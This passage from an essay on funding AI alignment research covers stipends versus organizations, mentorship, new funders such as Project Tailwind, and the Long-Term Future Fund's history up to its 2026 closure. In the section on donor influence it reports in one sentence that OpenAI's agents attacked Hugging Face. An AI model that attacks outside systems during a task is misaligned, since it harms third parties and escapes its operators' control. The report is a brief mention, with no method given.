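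HHMI holds its scientists accountable, but not right away. About 15% of them lost their appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, for a total of nearly 40%. Recent output had no clear effect on the first renewal decision but a strong effect on the second.

Donors often cite this study as evidence for funding people instead of projects, but it provides much less support for paying someone to work alone:

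- **They weren't isolated.** HHMI scientists kept their university jobs and typically led groups of 10 to 25 people.
- **HHMI's features came as a package.** They had long funding, freedom and excellent feedback all at once, so the study can't tell us how well freedom would work without the feedback.
- **They had more money.** Per dollar, HHMI scientists didn't publish more papers than NIH grantees.
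- **They were an elite.** Universities could nominate only a few people each. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to more ordinary scientists and that the feedback could get worse if the program grew.
- **The benefits were slow.** The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and separated only after four or five.

The method also can't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to do great work anyway. Nintil's blog post *hhmi and nih* calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true.

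A donor who judged HHMI scientists after one year would have seen no benefit, and most grants to individual alignment researchers last a year or less. Someone who expects extremely capable AI within three years should give this study very little weight, because the main benefit would come too late. For someone who expects it later, the study is a good argument for grants of several years, provided the funder also arranges for serious criticism.

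### What funders ask for, and what happens after a failure

Most funders ask little of individuals during a grant. OpenAI, for example, asked only for quarterly emails. American private foundations must collect reports, but these only have to show whether the grantee did the work, not whether it was worth doing.

Funders could set milestones, such as a working experiment by the fourth month. These are easy to check, but they tend to hold a researcher to a plan she wrote when she knew least about the problem. Capecchi would probably have missed any milestones based on his reviewers' advice. Funders might do better to ask every few months what she has learned, what she has dropped and why. Then a year without results would count against her only if she couldn't explain it well.

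Funders usually hold grantees accountable at renewal, by declining to pay for another period if the work has gone badly. This is in some ways a weak penalty, since another funder may step in, as happened with many of the projects on Linch's list.

A funder's decision not to renew a grant can be harsh for the researcher, since her income stops at once. HHMI's two-year wind-down would be expensive to copy, but a shorter one wouldn't be. Three months' extra pay on a $100,000 stipend costs $25,000. If a funder declined to renew 40% of its grantees, this would add an average of $10,000 per grantee across all grantees. The extra pay might also make it easier for the funder to say no.

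Short grants also make it hard for researchers to trust that support will continue. One independent researcher thought it was quite easy to get a first grant but saw no plan for keeping people in the field for ten years outside the big labs. Someone might need a year of study before doing a useful project, and two years away from a previous career could end it. He compared researchers who want to build up the field to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert who promises to pay once they reach town. Paying will do the man no good after they arrive, so a driver who foresees this may leave him there. The researcher, like the driver, helps first, by doing years of preparation. By the time she needs support from the alignment community, which is in the hitchhiker's position, giving it may look like a waste of money.

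In Manso's model, too, a funder can encourage more exploration by committing to keep paying after poor early results, even though stopping will look sensible at that point. A funder that decides every six months whether to continue a grant hasn't made that commitment, even if its staff are sympathetic.

### Do nonprofits get better feedback?

People who favor funding individuals counter that organizations can lack feedback too. A company that sells nothing useful eventually runs out of money, but a nonprofit with an aim like reducing the risk from AI may never find out whether it's succeeding. It can therefore stay inefficient for years, and the inefficiency gets worse as the organization grows and needs more coordination.

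This criticism of nonprofits is fair, but it applies to independent researchers too. One skeptic asked how paying one person instead of a small team would solve the problem, and it's hard to see how it could. Nobody can check whether a theory of AI agency will matter in 2035, regardless of whether the theorist has an employer.

Organizations provide internal criticism. Colleagues can tell a researcher that her experiment has a bug, even if nobody can tell the organization that its whole agenda is a mistake. A researcher working alone may get neither kind of criticism, but a grant to one person is easier to end. If a funder doesn't renew a $100,000 stipend, one person has to look for other work. Closing a nonprofit can put dozens out of a job, so its director has strong reasons to keep raising money for an agenda that has stopped producing results. Small groups probably do best here, because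 they have some internal criticism and a donor can still stop funding them.

### MATS and other mentored fellowships

In late 2024 the LTFF acknowledged that being a grantee was often quite a poor experience, and that trainees probably benefited a lot from more mentorship and the structure of an organization. The fund was asking for donations at the time, so it had little reason to advertise the weaknesses of its own grants. It planned to make fewer grants to people just starting out and more to people who could already do useful work, even if some of the latter would have been more productive in a research organization.

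Beginners need the most feedback and have the most trouble getting it. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* asks how people are supposed to learn alignment before they're good enough to join a selective group like MIRI. Existing organizations are small, and independent research depends on a patchwork of grants. Applicants often need to have studied for a long time before they can win one.

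MATS is one way to address this problem. Its mentors guide participants through what is often their first relevant paper, and can catch basic mistakes early and say when an idea isn't working. If Wentworth's estimate of three years saved is roughly right, this is a very cheap form of feedback.

But MATS ends, and the LTFF reported that usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to it for funding, many with competitive applications. MATS only postponed isolation for those who then went home to work alone, although they would at least have a mentor and some peers to write to. Mentors also tend to attract people to their own topics, so a donor who wants unusual research may get less of it.

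### Shared offices, research managers and incubators

A shared office gives independent researchers colleagues without an employer. They keep control of their agenda, but can ask the people around them for help and pick up tacit knowledge. The results on distance offer some indirect support for this, especially for the early stages of a project. But people who eat lunch together every day may come to dismiss the same ideas, and the donor would then fund less varied research. An office also doesn't help anyone who can't move to that city, and nobody in it has the authority to stop a failing project.

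A research manager can supply some of that discipline. She might meet each researcher weekly, help plan the work and ask uncomfortable questions about a project that hasn't moved in a month. If she earned $150,000 and managed ten people, she would cost $15,000 per researcher. But she can't be an expert on ten topics. She will notice that someone is stuck much sooner than she notices that someone is making rapid progress in the wrong direction, so her researchers still need technical critics. They can also ignore her advice unless the funder listens to her, though if it does, they may stop telling her about their problems.

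Incubators help new projects with practical needs, which might include advice, administration and computing. They may also negotiate as a group. When someone proposed an incubator for independent alignment researchers, one commenter suggested that it ask AI companies for access to their best models. The organizer had considered helping with computing but not with access, which would be much harder for a single researcher to get.

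However, an incubator with few places has to choose among topics. The same commenter didn't want it to give places to newcomers to agent foundations, the abstract theory of how agents reason and choose, because that work seemed unlikely to matter in time. Another commenter thought many more topics were worth pursuing without the newest models. A researcher with an unpopular idea would again have to persuade an organization before she could start. Incubators may also encourage people to become founders, and a good researcher who starts hiring will have less time for research.

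## The case for building organizations, and where new ones come from

Mentors, shared offices and incubators give independent researchers some of the benefits of a job. Donors could instead pay for more jobs by helping new alignment organizations start and existing ones grow. People who favor this often see independent research as a stopgap until an organization hires the researcher.

### More applicants than jobs

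Marius Hobbhahn argued for more organizations in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception. He acknowledged that this made him biased. His main evidence was the number of good people who couldn't find work. He thought the applicants to Apollo's hiring round at the time could have staffed a handful of new organizations, and he had seen MATS, Redwood and the AI companies reject people who clearly deserved a job somewhere.

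He guessed that suitable people outnumbered places by between two and twenty to one. The low figure counts people who could contribute within about a month, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Both figures are impressions and could easily be too high, because someone who applies for six places looks like six rejected candidates.

Hobbhahn saw independent research as a temporary answer for a few of these people. An experienced engineer with a family is unlikely to leave a secure job for a six-month grant, but she might for a salaried position at a new nonprofit. He also thought women were less willing than men to take the risk, though he had only anecdotes for this. If he's right, a funder that offers only stipends can recruit only people who can afford to accept them.

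He had replies to several objections:

- **Most new organizations fail.** He thought they would be worth funding even if more than half failed. Many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, or would have joined a capabilities team, and afterwards they could take their new skills elsewhere.
- **New organizations lock up talent that the big labs need.** Employees can leave, and the AI companies have more money, status and computing to attract them with.
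- **The best people get jobs anyway.** It's hard to tell in advance who the best people are, and even they do more with a team around them.
- **The field lacks good agendas, not organizations.** A new group can spend a year replicating or extending other people's work while it develops its own ideas.

The first reply applies well to junior staff but less well to founders and senior researchers, who usually already had valuable work. It has also weakened since 2023, because several safety organizations are now growing quickly and could hire some of the people a failed one would have employed.

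Hobbhahn also compared alignment, which he thought had 100 to 500 full-time workers, with the Manhattan Project's 130,000 and the Apollo program's 400,000. Matching them by the early 2030s would mean growing about tenfold every two years, which he doubted existing organizations could manage. But those projects needed many people to build things whose basic physics was already known. Alignment may not have work for 100,000 people until someone figures out what they should do.

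### Ideas that stay small

A second argument is that new organizations can staff promising research ideas that have too few people working on them. Adam Gleave, the LTFF manager who was wary of paying people to work alone for long, co-founded the nonprofit FAR AI to help fill a gap he saw in the field. A few agendas, mainly interpretability and training models on human feedback, had large teams, while many others had only one to three researchers. He thought some of these smaller agendas deserved much more work, but the big organizations had their own agendas and nobody else could supply the staff.

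FAR therefore hired engineers, junior scientists and people who could help write up results, and lent them to outside researchers with promising ideas. It planned to invest more in the ideas that worked. Its early projects included finding ways to beat superhuman game-playing programs and running a prize for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

This argument supports funding individuals too, since FAR needs somebody to have the idea first. AE Studio did something similar when it gave Carauleanu a team. But a donor who pays for twenty people to try new directions and never pays to expand the best one may get very little from any of them. The argument applies mostly to experiments, since four engineers won't necessarily help a theorist who is stuck on a definition.

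### How much new money might arrive?

In 2023 the main obstacle to new organizations was a lack of money. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund some, but one of its program officers warned that people who started an organization because of Hobbhahn's argument might still have trouble getting a grant. By 2026 many funders expected to have more money than there were organizations to fund.

They usually cite Ransohoff (2026), who estimates in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. Her inputs include the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May, and a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations on generous terms. An extra $50 billion a year, near the lower end of her range, would raise total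 American giving by about 8%, according to *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*.

These numbers cover giving to all causes, and nobody knows what share alignment will get. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts historically large increases in AI safety giving. Even 2% of $50 billion would be $1 billion a year, more than half of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

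The money may also not arrive. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, calls the estimate a rough calculation and wouldn't rely heavily on it, given earlier billionaires' poor record of keeping their pledges. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. Spending that over ten years would provide under $4 billion a year. Most of the rest of the estimate depends on share prices and on how much and how quickly other people decide to give.

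### What it takes to spend $100 million a year

EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), expects a lot of money to reach the field soon. It thinks a shortage of organizations limits the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount of money the field can spend well. It argues that fellowships and courses already find and train people, but that much less exists to help anyone start an organization.

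The table shows what $100 million a year would pay for at the per-person costs given earlier. The figure for Resolution was a guess based on fifty people and four years.

| Route | Cost per person-year | Grants needed | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual stipends | $100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Organizations of fifty, at Forethought's costs | $317,000 | 6 | 315 |
| Organizations of fifty, at Resolution's assumed costs | $800,000 | 2 or 3 | 125 |

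A thousand stipends would be hard to award. A funder that accepted the same share of applicants as the LTFF would need about 5,200 applications a year, nearly six times as many as the LTFF received. On the earlier assumptions about staff time, each $100,000 grant takes about 18 hours, including time spent on rejections, so the funder would need ten full-time grantmakers, each moving about $10 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's 2026 appeal for applicants, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, predicts that a new grantmaker will move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving says that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually just wait another year.

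So large organizations solve a problem for funders, but six directors would still have to find 315 people between them, many of them from the same pool as the stipend applicants. Most of the work of judging individuals moves from the funder to the organizations, which is an improvement if the organizations judge better or have more time.

Organizations can also absorb more money because they cost more per person. In the table, the most expensive route funds an eighth as many people as stipends do for the same money. Some of the extra money buys computing that the research needs, but some may only raise salaries. Almost any organization can find a way to spend another $10 million, so a donor should ask how much good research it could add with that money.

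### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders. *About Project Tailwind* explains why by comparing AI with older industries. Aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but AI has only begun to develop a similar safety system. Coefficient wants "philanthropic founders" to build the missing parts even though there's little profit in them. It takes submissions from the public, uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and plans pitch days with other groups.

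Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, test it and find a team |
| Seed | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months | Launch an organization and expand it |
| Scale | $20M to over $200M | not set | Back an exceptional founding team or a group with a strong record |

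At Forethought's cost per person, the largest seed grant would pay for about 21 people for three years, so an organization of fifty would probably need scale funding. Founders who make quick progress can apply for the next level of funding after three months.

Coefficient especially wants to hear from people with strong technical skills, research experience in machine learning, or a record of building companies, secure systems or teams. They don't need to use an idea from its list. It encourages competitive salaries and will consider public-benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose) as well as nonprofits. It advises anyone who can't commit several years to look for a job on an existing team instead, and says a founder whose idea needs another group's expertise or reputation might do better to start a new team within that group.

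Pre-seed money can go to an individual with no legal entity. For those 9 to 18 months, Coefficient is in effect funding a person, because the recipient decides whom to work with and can change the idea. But few people who want to do research alone would qualify, since the grant is supposed to lead to an organization. Coefficient also doesn't expect to answer every submission, so Tailwind is a poor replacement for a small fund that does.

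It's too early to judge Tailwind by its grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the launch announcement, gives two examples of organizations Coefficient wants to see, but Coefficient had approved both before the call opened. One is Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, is starting the other, an institute to get mathematicians working on AI safety. He received an initial $10 million 12 days after his first conversation with Coefficient. Both men were already well known, so we can't tell from these grants whether an open call can find good founders whom nobody at Coefficient has met.

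### Do organizations begin as funded people?

Someone who favors individual grants can reply that organizations can grow out of them. Hobbhahn himself did independent research on an LTFF stipend before he led Apollo. Rob Long founded Eleos AI after a grant of $7,200, and Timaeus began with a few regrants. The people who now think independent research is a stopgap may not have been able to build their organizations without it.

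EA Funds makes a similar argument about new projects. It says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone can run a pilot, and many institutional funders don't make grants that small. People who start something usually face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead, so more will try if the first money comes quickly and reliably. TAIF's grants will typically be below $150,000, which puts them just under Tailwind's minimum, and individuals can apply.

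First grants are cheap compared with the organizations that might follow. TAIF started with about $1 million, enough for forty grants of $25,000. If one in twenty eventually led to an organization of fifty people, the fund would have helped create two, which together could spend about $32 million a year at Forethought's cost per person. That success rate is made up, and the real one is hard to find. EA Funds says that many great organizations got their first check from the LTFF, but it doesn't say how many of the fund's 820 or more grants led to one.

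Some founders come from existing AI organizations rather than through grants. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, and about half of Resolution's founding team came from the AI Security Institute. Coefficient thinks many employees of AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. They may already have managed people, learned what a good project looks like and saved enough money to do without a stipend for a while. A fair comparison would measure what share of people from each background became founders, but nobody seems to have done this.

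Even if grants to individuals are a good source of founders, that only partly supports funding independent research. A donor who thinks people working alone never produce anything useful could still fund a few months of independent work so that the grantee can test an agenda and meet possible colleagues. But she would choose different people from a donor who wants original theory. She would prefer someone who likes managing, ask about hiring plans at renewal, and worry if the grantee was still working alone after three years. Wentworth, who has spent years developing his own theory, would disappoint her, but he could be the top choice of a donor who cares about the research itself.

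Hobbhahn's suggestion fits the first donor's aim. He thought two to five people could work together for about six months on independent funding, then either form an organization or part on good terms. He wanted funders to offer a standard six-month package of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000 for five people. This would cost as much per person as ordinary stipends or somewhat more, but the researchers would get daily criticism from the start and find out whether they could work together before renting an office.

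### Are there enough founders and research leaders?

Hobbhahn saw many more capable people than jobs, while Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. This apparent conflict may be partly due to increased funding. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and developing the field in 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. They also seem to be talking about different people. Hobbhahn was mostly counting applicants who could do good work in someone else's organization, while Coefficient is looking for people who can start and lead one.

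More money will help a good junior applicant only if somebody can supervise her. At one manager for every five researchers, an organization of fifty needs about eight managers, and the six organizations in the earlier example would need nearly fifty. Most research managers also have to know which experiments are worth running. *Open Thread 451*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Tsimerman's institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and expand to 30 to 100 by September 2027. Many will probably be new to alignment, and somebody will have to show them which mathematical problems matter for it.

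People disagree about whether independent research produces research leaders. Some think junior researchers rarely become senior without working alongside someone better, so a field full of people on short grants will stay junior. Others think the best junior researchers can lead a team after a year or two on their own. Hobbhahn pointed out that research leadership can be learned, and that many experienced people who could teach it had jobs at big labs where they mentored few newcomers. Both views could be right about different people, but the second describes only the top few, and a donor who needs fifty managers can't rely on them alone.

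New organizations also take leaders from old ones, so they aren't pure additions to the field. When a senior researcher leaves one safety group to found another, she becomes a director and the field loses an experienced mentor. The move is worth it if she can now bring in people who would otherwise have done something else.

One possible way around the shortage is to let one person propose an organization and another run it. Coefficient tries this in a parallel call for new funds in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* lets people propose a fund they don't want to run and use the first grant to look for a manager. Coefficient expects to wind down some of the projects it tries. The same arrangement could suit an alignment researcher who has a good agenda but doesn't want to run an organization, as long as she and the manager agree on who has the final say about the research.

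### Who influences the new organizations?

The expected money comes largely from the companies whose products alignment researchers study. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on OpenAI and Anthropic selling shares to the public. Stan also notes that Redwood, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood took part in that critical investigation anyway, but an organization that hopes to triple its budget with gifts from Anthropic's employees has a reason to be careful about what it says about Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to.

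Independent researchers can have the same donors and hopes as organizations. Several donors with different views would help both. The field is some way from that. Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's figures, and Transformer describes many personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, the movement Coefficient came out of.

A fall in the value of AI companies could hit nearly all of these donors at once. In October 2026, before Anthropic went public, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited a 10% estimate from Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. An organization that had hired fifty people because it expected donations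 would have to lay many of them off, while a funder that pays one-year stipends could award fewer the next year. But a crash might also mean that powerful AI is further away, which would make the need for the lost money less urgent.

### Can the money outrun the ideas?

If new groups copied or extended existing work for a year, as Hobbhahn suggests, this would keep people employed and teach them useful skills, but it would also put more people on directions that are already popular. In the earlier calculation about duplicated work, a fourth person on a direction added only about a third as much as someone on a new one. Ten new organizations starting with the same agenda would have this problem on a much larger scale, and each would have staff and donors who expect it to continue.

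More money can also do harm directly. Open Philanthropy gave an early grant to OpenAI, which became a leading developer of the technology that alignment researchers worry about. Hobbhahn answered that an organization with less than about $50 million couldn't train models near the frontier. This was somewhat reassuring in 2023, but Resolution's grant is more than three times that amount. Nobody has suggested that Resolution plans to build frontier models, and doing so now would cost far more. Still, funders making grants this large can no longer assume that the recipient has too little money to do much damage.

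In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a handful of advocacy groups in American AI policy are ready to take large donations and have every incentive to protect their position. He warns that giving them most of the money could provoke a backlash against the whole cause. The political part of his argument doesn't apply to research groups, because they don't have to win votes. His point about incumbents might apply, because donors in a hurry will tend to give to organizations they have heard of, and those organizations will then set the topics that new researchers learn.

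Funders still have reasons to hurry. An organization can't hire fifty good people in a month, so money that arrives in 2026 may be worth more than the same amount in 2028. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months matter disproportionately, and Coefficient also wants the field to be larger before the new donors arrive. Both want more founders, and EA Funds was raising money when it made the argument, but the point about hiring time is good.

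A donor can act on the case for building organizations without committing to fifty salaries. It could give several small teams a year of funding each to test an agenda, and promise more if the work goes well. This would show the donor which ideas deserve a large organization, and help the founders learn whether they want to run one. Coefficient Giving says that it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, and that not every organization should grow. That position will be harder to maintain if it keeps measuring its progress partly by how many dollars it gives away.

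## How funders' positions changed from 2017 to 2026

Funders in 2026 worry about having more money than good organizations to give it to. For much of the previous nine years, they worried about having too little money for the good organizations, and how they treated individual researchers depended heavily on how much money they had. They also learned about how well independent researchers do, but that seems to explain less of the change.

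### 2017 to 2021: the LTFF starts paying people

When the LTFF opened in 2017, few other funders made grants for AI safety. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy, and most of the money he gave out went to established groups such as MIRI. In late 2018 a team of part-time managers replaced him. They included Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, and Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a software company. The idea was that people who mostly do research or run projects can judge such work better than full-time grantmakers.

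In April 2019 the new team recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Three organizations got $250,000 between them, and the other 73% went to grants in individuals' names. Some of these people wanted to run an event or build a forecasting site, but several were independent researchers. Zhu, for example, recommended $30,000 each for three people working on basic concepts in AI safety. One drew on theoretical biology, another drew on category theory and neuroscience, and the third wanted to prove what an AI system can and can't represent. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for all three: he found their directions promising and learned a lot from talking to them.

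Money probably mattered here too. The fund had closed applications when a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000, so it accepted them for another two weeks. The gift equaled more than three-quarters of the amount granted in that round.

The round started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of the criticism concerned a $28,000 grant for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning, as prizes for about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka believed many of the community's best people had joined because of the book. But he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him, which he said was the weakest part of his case.

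The research grants raise a more serious problem, because one of Zhu's three researchers had founded the software company with him. Zhu disclosed this, and he was probably well placed to judge a former business partner. But a donor who had given the fund $50 online couldn't check his judgement, and an equally able stranger would have found it much harder to get the same grant.

The managers still supported funding individuals despite this argument. In the same round, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner, then a PhD student, who was looking for ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to help with the core problems of alignment, but he liked how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, asked for criticism early and soon produced something new. Four years later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report,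 Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Turner's work. He still disagreed with Turner about what to work on, but he counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from directions Habryka thought fruitless, and Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that showed his own view had been partly wrong.

By 2021 the LTFF could judge some independent researchers on work it had already funded. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) describe a $35,000 grant to Joe Collman, an independent researcher whom the fund had also supported in 2019 and 2020. Collman had found a new problem with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Adam Gleave thought Collman's next project had a lot of potential, but he also thought several years of funding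 should usually have led to a clearer record of finished work. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because risky research can take a long time to show results, and planned to put more weight on concrete output at any future renewal.

The same report announced that people could now apply to the fund at any time instead of waiting for a round, which helps a researcher whose stipend is about to run out. It also announced that grantees could decline to have a public report. This is understandable, because future employers may see a frank public assessment of a researcher, but it leaves donors with less to check.

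Open Philanthropy gave mainly to institutions, including universities, MIRI and OpenAI. From 2018 it also ran a fellowship for PhD students in machine learning, and it paid some individuals directly. Andrei Alexandru, for example, received money from Open Philanthropy to teach himself AI before the LTFF funded his master's degree in 2021. By one count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 with a median of $239,000, while the LTFF made 135 with a median of $19,000.

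This looks more like a division of labor than a disagreement. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for many small grants to individuals without having to assess them itself.

### 2022 and 2023: FTX's money arrives and disappears

In February 2022 the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund. It hoped to give at least $100 million in its first year, about three times what the LTFF gave in its whole existence. Some of its grant money went through regrantors.

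FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and some people never received grants they had been promised. Others left their grants unspent in case a court demanded the money back. According to one person in the field, the easy funding had encouraged many people to join and start projects. Some shouldn't have been funded, but others were good and had founders who lacked connections or didn't write good proposals. When the money disappeared, all these projects turned to the remaining funders at about the same time.

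The LTFF's monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. By July 2023 it had $992,871 left, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

Of every 100 grants that the fund would have made in early 2022, about 72 would have met the new standard. If the fund then delayed 40% of those, the two steps together would have left only about 43 grants paid on time. The acceptance rate fell by a similar proportion, from 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023 to 19.3% over the next 11 months.

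The table shows what happened to the fund's grants. The 2025 figures are Manifund's estimates and may leave some grants out.

| Period | Grants | Total | Per month | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2M | $760,000 | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4M | $490,000 | $38,000 |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.2M | $100,000 | $58,000 |

The average grant hardly changed between the first two periods, so the fund seems to have saved money by turning more people down. Habryka had considered cutting stipends sharply instead and accepting that some talented people would leave. He was unsure, partly because growing public concern about AI might soon bring in more money.

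A funder's later doubts about a grant may also reflect a shortage of money rather than the grantee's performance. Linchuan Zhang recommended the $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets in early 2022. By June 2023 the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he was less sure about the grant because $200,000 had become much harder to replace.

Organizations suffered too, but they had more ways to cope. Gleave, who by then ran FAR AI, suggested negotiating harder with suppliers, using cheaper office space and earning interest on idle cash. Open Philanthropy also sometimes gave exit grants to organizations it stopped supporting. Someone living on a six-month stipend has few costs to cut except living expenses.

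One participant in a 2023 discussion thought a well-known organization might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF, because the two grants took similar administrative work and the organization was easier to trust. Another replied that funding depended on whether the grantmakers already knew the applicant, and that people they know are also more likely to found organizations. The second explanation fits the LTFF better, since the LTFF kept funding Turner and Wentworth. If it is right, the funding shortage mostly hurt individuals whom grantmakers didn't yet know.

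The LTFF's shortage was partly a problem with its own donors, because other funders still had money. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, his 2023 announcement of a new program, Habryka complained that donors often wait to see whether somebody else will pay first, which can leave a small project in doubt for months. He wanted most applicants to get an answer within two weeks, though he didn't expect to manage this in the first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $21.29 million in the second half of 2023, slightly above the top of its estimated range. That included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed, nearly twice what the LTFF gave over 11 months.

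The LTFF was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This made the fund more independent, but it also made individual researchers' stipends depend more on how well each fundraising campaign went.

### 2024 and 2025: fewer grants for beginners

In late 2024, the LTFF decided to fund fewer beginners and planned to support more people who were already successful in another field.

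The fund's main reason was that beginners had better options than before. BlueDot taught introductory courses, MATS provided mentors, and companies, universities and governments were more willing to hire junior researchers and train them on the job. The fund also thought that its grantees often had a poor experience and that trainees would benefit from more mentoring. Of the reasons funders gave in these years, this second one comes closest to a lesson about independent researchers. But it applies mostly to beginners, and the fund still wanted to pay for experienced researchers outside the AI companies.

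In the same statement, the LTFF said it should probably keep operating until robust replacements existed. It thought no other funder combined open applications, small grants, technical knowledge of AI safety, independence from AI companies and a willingness to back strange projects. When Zhang joined in January 2022, people were seriously discussing closing the fund and handing its work to another organization, but nearly three years later many of the proposed replacements hadn't materialized.

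According to Manifund's figures, the LTFF made only about 20 grants in all of 2025, down from about 20 a month in 2022 and early 2023. Most of the decline in its support for individuals therefore came before it closed.

Open Philanthropy had grown by February 2025, when it opened a call for technical AI safety research with about $40 million to spend over five months. Independent researchers could apply alongside universities, nonprofits and companies, and grants could cover anything from one project's costs to starting a new organization. But its average AI safety grant that year was about $1.76 million, so individuals can't have received much of its total AI safety funding.

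### 2026: the LTFF closes

The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. That is slightly less than Redwood Research received from Coefficient in a single grant in November 2025, which *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts at $36 million.

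The fund's chair, Caleb Parikh, gave several reasons for stepping back. Other funders now made many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and building the field. He and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and grants to individuals could be legally awkward. None of these reasons was that independent research had failed, and Parikh described some unusual grants, including ones to individuals, as among those he had been most excited about.

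He had also come to doubt that a lack of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field mostly needed to get better at noticing important things that others had missed and acting on them. Coefficient, by contrast, says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. The two may be describing different jobs, since Coefficient already has many proposals it likes, while the LTFF existed partly to find people nobody else had noticed.

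Parikh saw a conflict in the LTFF's design, because small grants take focused staff time but he didn't think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field. Of the fund's two main successors, the TAIF has full-time staff, while Lightcone Commons pays people who mostly do other work. The LTFF planned to send about a quarter of its remaining money to the TAIF and have its own managers allocate the rest, mainly through the first Lightcone round.

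### What replaced it?

The TAIF opened on 11 August, according to the EA Forum post *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The post mostly argues for creating new organizations, but individuals can still apply to the fund at any time. EA Funds says many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. It keeps applications open because it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for. Much the same argument supports backing unusual individuals.

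EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. It hasn't promised a response time yet. It plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and it wants people to judge the TAIF by those reports instead of the launch announcement. The share of grants that go to people who don't plan to hire anyone will show how much of the LTFF's old role the TAIF has kept.

In *Lightcone Commons*, which Habryka announced in July (Habryka, 2026), evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors can rank projects themselves or choose evaluators to follow. When two donors want to fund the same grant, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor has $6 million in the round and would give a researcher up to $40,000, while another has $2 million and would give her up to $60,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, and the second donor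 pays the remaining $20,000, so each pays $30,000 in total.

This arrangement could suit unusual researchers, because one evaluator with enough money behind them can get someone funded and nobody can veto the grant. Individuals can apply, and Lightcone Commons offers fiscal sponsorship to those whose work counts as charitable, according to its *Apply for funding*. Evaluators can also recommend people who haven't applied.

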